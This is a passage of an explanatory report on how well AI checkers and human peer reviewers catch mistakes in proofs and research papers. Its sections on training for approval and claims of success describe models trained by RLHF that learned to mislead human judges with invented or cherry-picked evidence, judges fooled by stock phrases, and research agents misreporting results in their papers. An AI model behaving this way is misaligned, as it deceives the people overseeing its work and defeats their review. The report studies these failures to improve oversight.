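Weaker checkers in this test accepted almost every step. Even ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model, accepted flawed steps. Pandit and colleagues describe two of them, both of which left out part of the argument. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were always equal after showing it for a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and omitted one.

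Missing steps seem to be hard for both people and models to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) altered chains of reasoning by removing a premise, adding a contradiction or adding a fabrication, and both groups had the most difficulty with the removals. A reader can find a contradiction or fabrication in the text, but can find an omission only by knowing what should have been there. GPT-4o's mistake about the primes was an omission. So is using only part of a dataset without saying so, which Luo and colleagues found in papers by automated research systems.

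*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted as correct, 46% contained an unjustified leap, another 13% were incomplete, and 13% had a calculation error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller and weaker checker, accepted 251 wrong proofs on the same benchmark, with a broadly similar mix of faults. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 sound proofs, against 17 for the smaller model, nearly always because it was too strict. Some of its advantage in catching errors may therefore come from a harsher standard instead of better judgement.

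### Checkers that share the author's blind spots

A stronger model can be better at checking other models' work but worse at checking its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine sets of problems and grouped the models by family, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen3. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

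Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work as they go. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already corrected every mistake it can recognise gains little from reading its answer again, because the remaining mistakes are the ones it doesn't recognise. The phrase counts support this explanation but don't prove it, since a model can write "let me check" and then check badly.

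*Verification Mirage* (2026) measures the effect of self-checking more directly, on questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was overall and how easy each model's mistakes were to accept, all six models had 2.3 to 8.5 times higher odds of accepting their own wrong answers than those of other models. A checker that accepts 30% of comparable wrong answers by others would accept about 50% of its own at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end.

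Adding more AI checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on automatic graders, the errors of nine leading models used as judges overlap so much that together the models are worth about two independent votes. An agent's detection rate on other models' mistakes will therefore overstate how well it audits its own research, and probably also how well it audits the work of closely related models.

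### Training for approval

Strong models also differ from weak ones in their training, and one common kind of training could make mistakes harder to find. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. The reward model gives a low reward to an answer with a flaw it detects, but if it misses the flaw, the answer earns as much as a correct one.

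In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 600 are sound, 300 have a flaw that the judge notices and 100 have a flaw that the judge misses. If training stops the model from writing drafts with flaws the judge notices, and the other two kinds stay in proportion, the next 1,000 drafts will contain about 857 sound ones and 143 with a hidden flaw. The error rate *p* falls from 40% to 14%, the same judge's detection rate *d* falls from 75% to zero, and the undetected error rate *U* rises from 10% to 14%.

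The error rate among accepted drafts, *R*, is 14% both times, because training has already removed the drafts the judge would have rejected. People who read only accepted drafts are no worse off, but the judge's review no longer adds anything. A reviewer who checks something the judge never saw, such as the code, may still catch some of the 143.

Real training also changes the proportions of sound and flawed drafts. The share of sound drafts grows if the model gets better at the task, and the share with hidden flaws grows if a convincing wrong draft is easier to write than a right one.

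Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens, using two small models. One chose between two answers to questions about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They paid 35 people to judge the story answers, allowing three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes for each.

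Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. The table shows how people judged the work before and after. Its figures for wrong answers that people approved cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Mistaken judgements, before | Mistaken judgements, after |
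|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The miss rate grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 while the error rate stayed about the same, so undetected errors increased by roughly the same factor. With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The models also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. A technique that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

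In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that paper's result. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they found that the code behind the story experiment cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story, so training could only teach the model to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

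They repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both models enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the language model was exploiting the reward. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain on the programming task. The first author of the original study told them that human judges in earlier work did not have the whole story either.

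The criticism weakens the original study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is consistent with the mechanism. Training produced better answers when the judge could see what made an answer right, and persuasion when the judge could not. A judge who reads only a research manuscript is closer to the second situation, because the text does not show problems such as a leaked test set.

Chandna and colleagues did not use human judges, so their results do not show whether the remaining wrong answers were harder to catch. But the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, so undetected errors could have become more common only if the miss rate (the share of wrong answers that judges fail to catch) had grown by a factor of more than roughly 1.8. Wen and colleagues measured a miss rate of 46.7% with the same type of reward. From that starting point, the rate would have had to exceed roughly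 85%, and the highest they recorded was 70%. Training with a well-informed judge therefore probably reduced undetected errors.

Developers increasingly use models as judges in training, but these judges can be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept a wrong answer about 81% of the time on average, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The survey also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a judge that scored each step of the model's reasoning. When they reworded the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in score disappeared, so much of the apparent improvement was in the phrasing.

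Good writing can sway human judges too. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers by several chatbots over three rounds in *Plausibility as Failure*. They found that raters relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser, and let well-written wrong answers pass.

### Claims of success

An agent can also misreport its own work, by describing a result it never obtained or calling an unfinished task done. Training agents for approval could encourage this, because a judge who doesn't open the files rewards a false claim of success as much as a true one.

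Research agents misreport results at very different rates. In the papers that Zhang and colleagues inspected, mismatches between the paper and the agent's own files were about six times as common for Claude Code as for Codex. Both agents date from the same period, so the difference probably reflects how their developers built and trained them more than any general advance in ability. People or other agents found all the misreported results described earlier by checking the underlying work. Each study examined one set of agents at one time, so the studies do not show whether misreporting is becoming rarer.

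An AI checker can pass a flawed solution even when the solution admits that it is incomplete. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system in which a single model writes a proof, checks it under separate instructions and revises it until it passes. In one run on advanced olympiad-style problems, the system returned a solution that a separate grader judged wrong. The solution included the statement "I have not found a complete solution" and went on to claim two partial results. The same model, acting as checker, had passed it five times in a row. Repeated revision had produced something the checker would accept, and agents that revise a paper until an AI reviewer approves it run the same risk.

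### Reasons to expect mistakes to become easier to find

Stronger models can also make their work easier to check by marking the claims they are unsure of, citing sources that a program can look up, and supplying tests with their code. These give a reviewer something to examine besides the argument itself. RefChecker, which detected 97% of bad references but also raised many false alarms, shows how much it helps when a mistake can be looked up.

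Tests protect against hidden errors only if the author has not optimised the work to pass them. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students judging programs could write and run their own tests but still approved 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. A reviewer who runs only the tests supplied with a paper is in a weaker position than those students.

Pandit and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism: checking a solution may be easier than writing one. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each marked their own olympiad solutions, they marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly on all but a few problems. This is a low bar, because a checker that accepted every step would be right about only the sound ones, so its score would equal the share written correctly. A higher score shows only that the checker rejected more flawed steps than sound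 ones.

Checkers have improved. Pandit and colleagues scored them by averaging the share of sound steps they accepted and the share of flawed steps they rejected, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 reached 56%, and GPT-5, released a few months later, reached 87%. Checkers also did better when they reasoned for longer, but taking a majority vote among many quick verdicts barely helped. If checkers keep improving as fast as the models they check, *d* need not fall, provided the checker comes from a different model family. The comparisons in this section mostly hold the checker fixed while the author gets stronger, which describes human reviewers better than AI reviewers.

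No published experiment appears to have given the same reviewers whole papers by weaker and stronger 2026 models and measured how many serious mistakes they caught in each group. *AdvancedMathBench* and *Verification Mirage* are recent, but the first covers proofs and the second covers questions about medical images. Reviewers of a paper can rerun its code on its data, which reviewers of an olympiad proof cannot do, but they seldom have the time. Such an experiment would need a reliable list of the mistakes in each paper, including those that every reviewer missed. In the studies above, that list came from an answer key or from hundreds of hours of expert marking.

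## How many mistakes do human reviewers catch?

In three trials from 1998 and 2008, human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the major errors that researchers had planted in medical papers. Every test paper contained at least eight serious flaws. A strong AI model would leave fewer mistakes per paper, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

### Trials with planted errors

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine pain and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who returned a review, 199 recommended what to do with the paper.

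| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |

Overall, these reviewers found about 34% of the major errors, and 68% of reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

In a randomised trial in the same year, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and got 221 reports, which commented on an average of two weaknesses. This number did not differ significantly when the authors' names were hidden, when reviewers were asked to sign their reports, or when reviewers did not know they were in a study.

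The largest of the three trials tested whether training helps. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer was asked to assess the same three papers, each of which had nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and that the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors, so individual reviewers differed widely.

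Shortly after the training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months later the advantage had disappeared. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four randomised trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the trials' results were inconsistent and the pooled estimate was very uncertain. Experience doesn't seem to be a good guide to review quality either. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most background variables, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict a reviewer's ratings.

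Reviewers caught similar shares of the planted mistakes in each trial (34%, 25%, and 29% to 33%), although the trials used different papers and reviewers. This is a fair replication within medicine. Reviewers do no better with mistakes that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions 260 readers who missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in one trial report, finding about two each.

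Counts of reported errors can understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to report more. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, one reviewer from a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors recalled telling the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to say more.

These are also shares of errors found, whereas *d* is the share of flawed papers caught. The fictitious migraine paper contained ten major errors, and 59% of the reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to reject it. If a paper had only one major error and each of three reviewers independently had a one-in-three chance of finding it, at least one of them would find it 70% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because reviewers seem to notice the same errors. In all three papers that Schroter and colleagues used,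 the error reviewers reported most often was biased randomisation (a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments).

### Telling good from bad, and being willing to reject

Every paper in these trials was flawed, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time. Trained *BMJ* reviewers recommended rejection more often than untrained ones (92% and 84% in the two trained groups, against 76%), but this doesn't show whether training made them better judges or only harsher ones. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who did not know who had written the paper were less harsh, with about half the odds of recommending rejection, but they commented on just as many weaknesses.

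Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that a reviewer ends up with some degree of suspicion about each paper. Among sound papers, the suspicion follows a bell curve. Among flawed papers, it follows the same curve shifted upwards, and the reviewer rejects every paper above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity index *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is not the same thing as the detection rate *d*. The formula that Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use is, in the symbols of the earlier sections,

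*d*′ = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.64 for 5%.

Suppose one reviewer catches 50% of flawed papers and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, while a second catches 79% and wrongly rejects 20%. Both have a *d*′ of about 1.64, so they are equally good at telling flawed papers from sound ones, but the second has a lower threshold for rejecting a paper. Given 1,000 papers, 100 of them flawed, the second reviewer lets through 21 flawed papers instead of 50 but rejects 180 sound ones instead of 45.

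The same formula shows how much harder omissions are to spot than other mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* had 800 online workers each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text, then say whether its reasoning contained an error. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had introduced errors into the others. The last column applies the formula to the study's percentages.

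| Explanation | People who reported an error | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

People were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other two kinds of error. Omissions were also the most common fault in the unaltered explanations from the six AI models studied. People missed 61% of omissions and 31% of contradictions, so a model that replaced each contradiction with an omission would roughly double its undetected errors.

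A confident tone ("clearly", "without doubt") cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about two fifths compared with a neutral tone. Readers who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report errors in the reasoning behind it, a common concern about referees who like a paper's conclusion.

These readers were not experts, each saw a single explanation, and moral questions seldom have a provable answer, so we can't infer much about professional reviewers from the percentages. The ranking probably generalizes better, since AI checkers of mathematical proofs also accept arguments with missing steps.

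### When mistakes become rare

People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect, which Wolfe and colleagues described in 2005, is well established for visual search. Naito expects reviewers of AI output to miss a disproportionate share of rare errors too.

Part of the effect may be a change of threshold. Imagine a reviewer with a *d*′ of 1.64 who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible and considers a missed flaw exactly as bad as a wrongful rejection. The best threshold, in standard deviations above the centre of the curve for sound papers, is

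*d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′.

The threshold rises as *p* falls, because a suspicious-looking paper is more likely to be sound when few papers are flawed. The table shows what this reviewer would do at four error rates.

| Error rate *p* | Detection rate *d* | False-alarm rate *f* | Caught *C* | Undetected *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 21% | 39.7% | 10.3% |
| 30% | 62% | 9% | 18.6% | 11.4% |
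| 10% | 30% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The detection rate falls from 79% to 2.4% as errors become rarer, even though the reviewer's ability stays the same. Undetected errors become a little more common as the error rate drops from 50% to 30%, then less common as it drops further. Between error rates of 10% and 1%, undetected errors become about seven times rarer, while caught errors become more than a hundred times rarer.

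The reviewer's priorities matter as much as the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, a reviewer who considers a missed flaw nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection would use the same threshold as the first reviewer at 50%, and would still catch 79% of flawed papers. Editors can therefore counteract this part of the effect by telling reviewers how much a missed flaw matters, but reviewers will then raise more false alarms.

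The laboratory results should apply only partly to reading a paper. In a typical visual search, a person decides within seconds whether one kind of target is present. The reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, could reread any passage and had to look for many kinds of fault. Journals also reject many submissions, so their reviewers are used to saying no. The effect seems more likely when people approve a long run of mostly sound work, such as when a researcher reads the daily output of a group of agents.

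### Relying on a good checker

Attention can also slip when a machine has already checked the work. Gan and Gan summarise a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people with an imperfect decision aid follow its wrong advice and miss problems it does not flag. Experts did this too, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who assessed job applications with a stronger AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a weaker one, which suggests that a better aid can make the problem worse.

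A journal reviewer is in a similar position when a program has already cleared the reference list or the statistics. The program's report covers only what it tests, and a reviewer who reads it as a general endorsement may not check the rest of the paper. But recruiters judging a stack of similar applications do more repetitive work than reviewers, so the size of the effect in peer review is unknown.

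People who rely on a checker for years may also lose the skill to work without it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several hospitals introduced AI that points out adenomas, doctors working without it found at least one in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Gan and Gan, who cite the study, warn that it was observational and can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. Like *C*, this figure is a caught rate, so it would also have fallen if fewer patients had had adenomas.

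Aviation offers more indirect support. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flight practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well a pilot flew a precise approach by hand. In peer review, skill seems to fade even without automation. EASE's *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011) summarises a study in which the editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rated every review over 14 years. Most reviewers' scores declined slowly but steadily.

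Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that pays for both practice and mistakes and tries to keep the total cost low. When the automated checker is better, human skill adds less to the result, so the organisation pays for less practice. The table shows results from a simulation in which the checker works for a long time and then fails, with a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout. The percentages come from parameters Gan and Gan chose, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of a real workplace.

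| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it fails | Ten periods after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People keep doing all their routine practice with the weakest checker but do none with the strongest. When the strongest checker fails, they catch barely a fifth of the errors, and they recover because the organisation starts retraining immediately.

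The strongest checker is still the better choice on average. Over a long run of working and failing periods, an organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, against 23.0%. The model assumes that errors are as frequent during failures as at other times, and the comparison depends heavily on this. In research, a checker could fail because it meets a new kind of mistake that it cannot recognise, and such mistakes might become common at the same time. Retraining would not begin, because nobody would announce the failure. Gan and Gan propose testing the checker regularly on fresh cases to reveal such silent failures.

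Skill and strictness can partly replace each other. When the strongest checker fails, the modelled organisation can raise its detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% without retraining by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%.

### Do people check AI output at all?

The experiments above tested people who had been asked to look for mistakes, which people who use AI on their own may not do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those asked about checking said they check its output at least some of the time.

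The responses are self-reported, and "some of the time" could describe somebody who checks one answer in twenty. The survey also doesn't measure how many checks were good enough to catch mistakes. It suggests that most people know they ought to check, so a lack of awareness is probably not the main obstacle.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This result does not show whether scientists check enough.

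### Setting the amount of checking by rule

Editors and laboratories can fix the amount of checking in advance, so that it doesn't depend on how many mistakes reviewers expect. A journal could pick one in ten accepted papers at random and have someone rerun the code and examine the data. If these audits caught 80% of the flawed papers they covered, the journal would catch 8% of all the flawed papers it accepted, whatever the error rate. The direct gain is small, but auditors would keep their skills, and authors who know they may be audited have a reason to check their own work.

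Checklists help reviewers notice omissions by reminding them what a report should contain. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), early-career researchers received brief training and an online tool based on CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials. They judged whether trial reports left out required information more accurately than the journals' usual review process did. The experiment covered the completeness of reports, not the correctness of their conclusions, and its authors say the procedure should still be evaluated in use.

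Other professions already have rules to keep people in practice, and Gan and Gan list several from the United States. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest that people who check AI output should similarly do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular tests without it, and be supervised if they fall below the minimum. The tests can use planted errors where natural ones are too rare, as in the bonus tasks that Yin and colleagues proposed for paid checkers.

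Rules like these cost more as the machine improves. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the strongest checker has costs about 15% higher per period if it must always be able to detect half of the errors on its own. The organisations with the two weaker checkers would meet this requirement anyway. Somebody also has to measure compliance. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later its auditor found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often they did.

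Human reviewers are limited most by time. Naito describes evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A rule that requires thorough review will have the same result if reviewers aren't given enough time to follow it.

Conferences have found some of those reviewing hours. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8%, and its number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a reciprocal-reviewing requirement. Gan and Gan note that the requirement did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. The number of area chairs grew by only 31.9%, so the average load per area chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

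Editors can test whether such rules work by measuring *d*′ directly, provided that reviewers also see sound papers. Gan and Gan estimate that 100 flawed and 100 sound cases give *d*′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish reviewers who catch half of the errors from those who catch 90% at the same false-alarm rate, but not to detect a slight decline from one year to the next. At two hours a paper, the test would take about 400 hours of reviewing.

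## Can AI reviewers catch what human reviewers miss?

AI reviewers find problems that human reviewers of the same paper did not mention, but miss some that the humans find. In tests with planted errors, the best AI reviewer usually catches more than half of them, for a few dollars a paper or less. Different AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second one helps less than its own detection rate suggests. There seems to be no published test in which people and current models looked for the same planted errors.

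### Six tests with planted errors

In most of these tests, researchers introduce an error into a passage of a sound paper, usually with a language model, and record the change. An AI reviewer reads the altered paper, and a judge, usually another model, decides whether any of the reviewer's comments describes the planted error. The score is the share of planted errors found, so it estimates *d* for a single error, not for a whole paper.

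An earlier benchmark, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025), took papers accepted by ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages to undermine one of each paper's main claims. Five models then read the 713 altered papers and listed up to ten suspect passages in each, the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, but its list included the planted error only 39.1% of the time, and its top three passages included it only 19.2% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because GPT-5 and Gemini each discarded the errors they had planted that they judged too easy or could find themselves, which removed about 61% of Gemini's errors and 93% of GPT-5's.

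Later benchmarks were designed differently. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models each plant 10 to 20 errors in papers that conferences had selected for oral presentation. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and tested whole review systems as well as models on their own. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. His first set was too easy to distinguish the models, so he made a harder one, partly by deleting information instead of changing it. For *SciReview* (2026), experts wrote the research texts and planted the errors.

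*Auditing AI peer reviewers* has the most detailed design. It uses 15 astrophysics preprints posted on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints posted on one day in July, all after every tested model's training cutoff. Each paper has one clean copy and three altered copies. An altered copy contains four errors: a misreported citation, a wrong number, a faulty formula and a general inconsistency. Each error is subtle, clear or blatant. Twelve reviewers looked for the 357 errors.

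| Benchmark | Papers | Best single reviewer | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 altered versions, machine learning | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Tu and colleagues | 46, machine learning | GPT-5, section by section | 62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24, eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 10, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| *SciReview* | Expert-written research texts | GPT-5.4 | 62% |
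| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 15, astrophysics | SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 15, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |

(OpenAIReview is an open-source program from a University of Chicago lab, and SKEPTHICAL is a system that combines several models with checking tools. In both cases, the people who ran the test also built the system.)

GPT-5 scored 39% on one benchmark and 62% on another because the errors, instructions and scoring differed. The scores in the table are therefore comparable only within a benchmark, and they can't be used to rank all the reviewers or measure how fast they improved. Differences within a benchmark are large. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With detailed instructions of nearly 6,000 words,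 they found 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3%. The detection rate a journal gets from "AI review" could therefore vary widely with the model and the instructions.

### Which mistakes get past them

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, detection generally rose with severity, except among "general" errors. The subtle general errors were cosmetic, such as a typo or a broken reference, and the capable reviewers caught an average of 54% of them in astrophysics and 71% in machine learning. The clear general errors included methods that conflict with the results and evidence that appears nowhere else in the paper, and the reviewers caught only 41% of these in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning. A typo does not count toward *p*, so the benchmark's overall scores include credit for finding errors that don't matter.

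Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85% of flaws in experimental design or analysis, 83% of false claims and 70% of faulty arguments, but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript. A single prompt to the same model found 59.8% of errors overall, and most of OpenAIReview's advantage over it came from errors in prose. The program reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which helps it notice when a late passage contradicts an early one but not when a single equation has a flipped sign.

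Omissions were the hardest errors for AI reviewers to find, as they were for people. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one of the seven, he removed the statement about preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and the sentence confirming that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

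The evidence on omissions is mixed, though. Tu and colleagues found that missing ethical disclosures were among the easier errors to detect and exaggerated claims among the harder ones. Reviewers may notice these omissions because they expect every paper to include ethical disclosures.

### False alarms

A reviewer can raise its score by commenting on everything. GPT-5.5 running without extended reasoning made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Litvak did not check whether the more than 600 other comments were right. Some may describe flaws that were in the papers before he planted the errors.

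In *SciReview*, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, the most of any model tested. When a single false alarm disqualified the whole review, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. Which model is the better reviewer depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes the person who has to follow it up.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measures false alarms more directly, using clean copies of papers. SKEPTHICAL raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and judges found about three of them clearly false. It raised 99 on the machine-learning papers, about four of them false. For single models with detailed instructions, between 3% and 23% of flags were judged false. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general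 issues.

These figures are shares of flags, not of papers, so they are not the false-alarm rate *f*. SKEPTHICAL raised about seven flags per clean astrophysics paper, and most of them pointed to real or arguable problems. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would reject far too many, so someone still has to decide which flags matter. The judgements of which flags are false are also fairly uncertain, because the three AI judges who assessed general issues agreed only moderately (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58). Judges agreed closely on whether a review had found a planted error (0.90 to 0.93).

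Instructions change how readily AI reviewers flag errors, as they do for human reviewers. A 471-word prompt listing the kinds of error to look for raised GPT-5.5's detection rate on the astrophysics papers from 60.5% to 68.9%, but it also raised the share of false flags from 8.7% to 17.1%.

Users complain about false alarms too. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and analysed 1,360 reviews. Visitors disliked 283 comments and liked 407, and an AI judge attributed 39% of the dislikes to comments describing problems that didn't exist. Visitors voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes are weak evidence of how often the comments were wrong.

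### AI and human reviewers on the same papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of real papers with no planted errors. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' published peer reviews and the rest from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were about level with that reviewer.

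The comparison slightly favours the models, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper while the human reports averaged nearly nine, and a reviewer who lists only the most important points tends to score better per point. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. The scientists traced most of these to three weaknesses: ignorance of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, and overstating minor issues.

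About a quarter of the AI criticisms (26%) had no counterpart in any human review. In one example, the AI reviewer ran a test that a busy human reviewer seldom would. It opened the code submitted with a chemistry paper on a method for simulating molecules and saw that the code passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking whether the solver could handle it. It then ran the solver on a difficult matrix and got an error. One of the human reviewers had asked for a comparison with a common alternative method.

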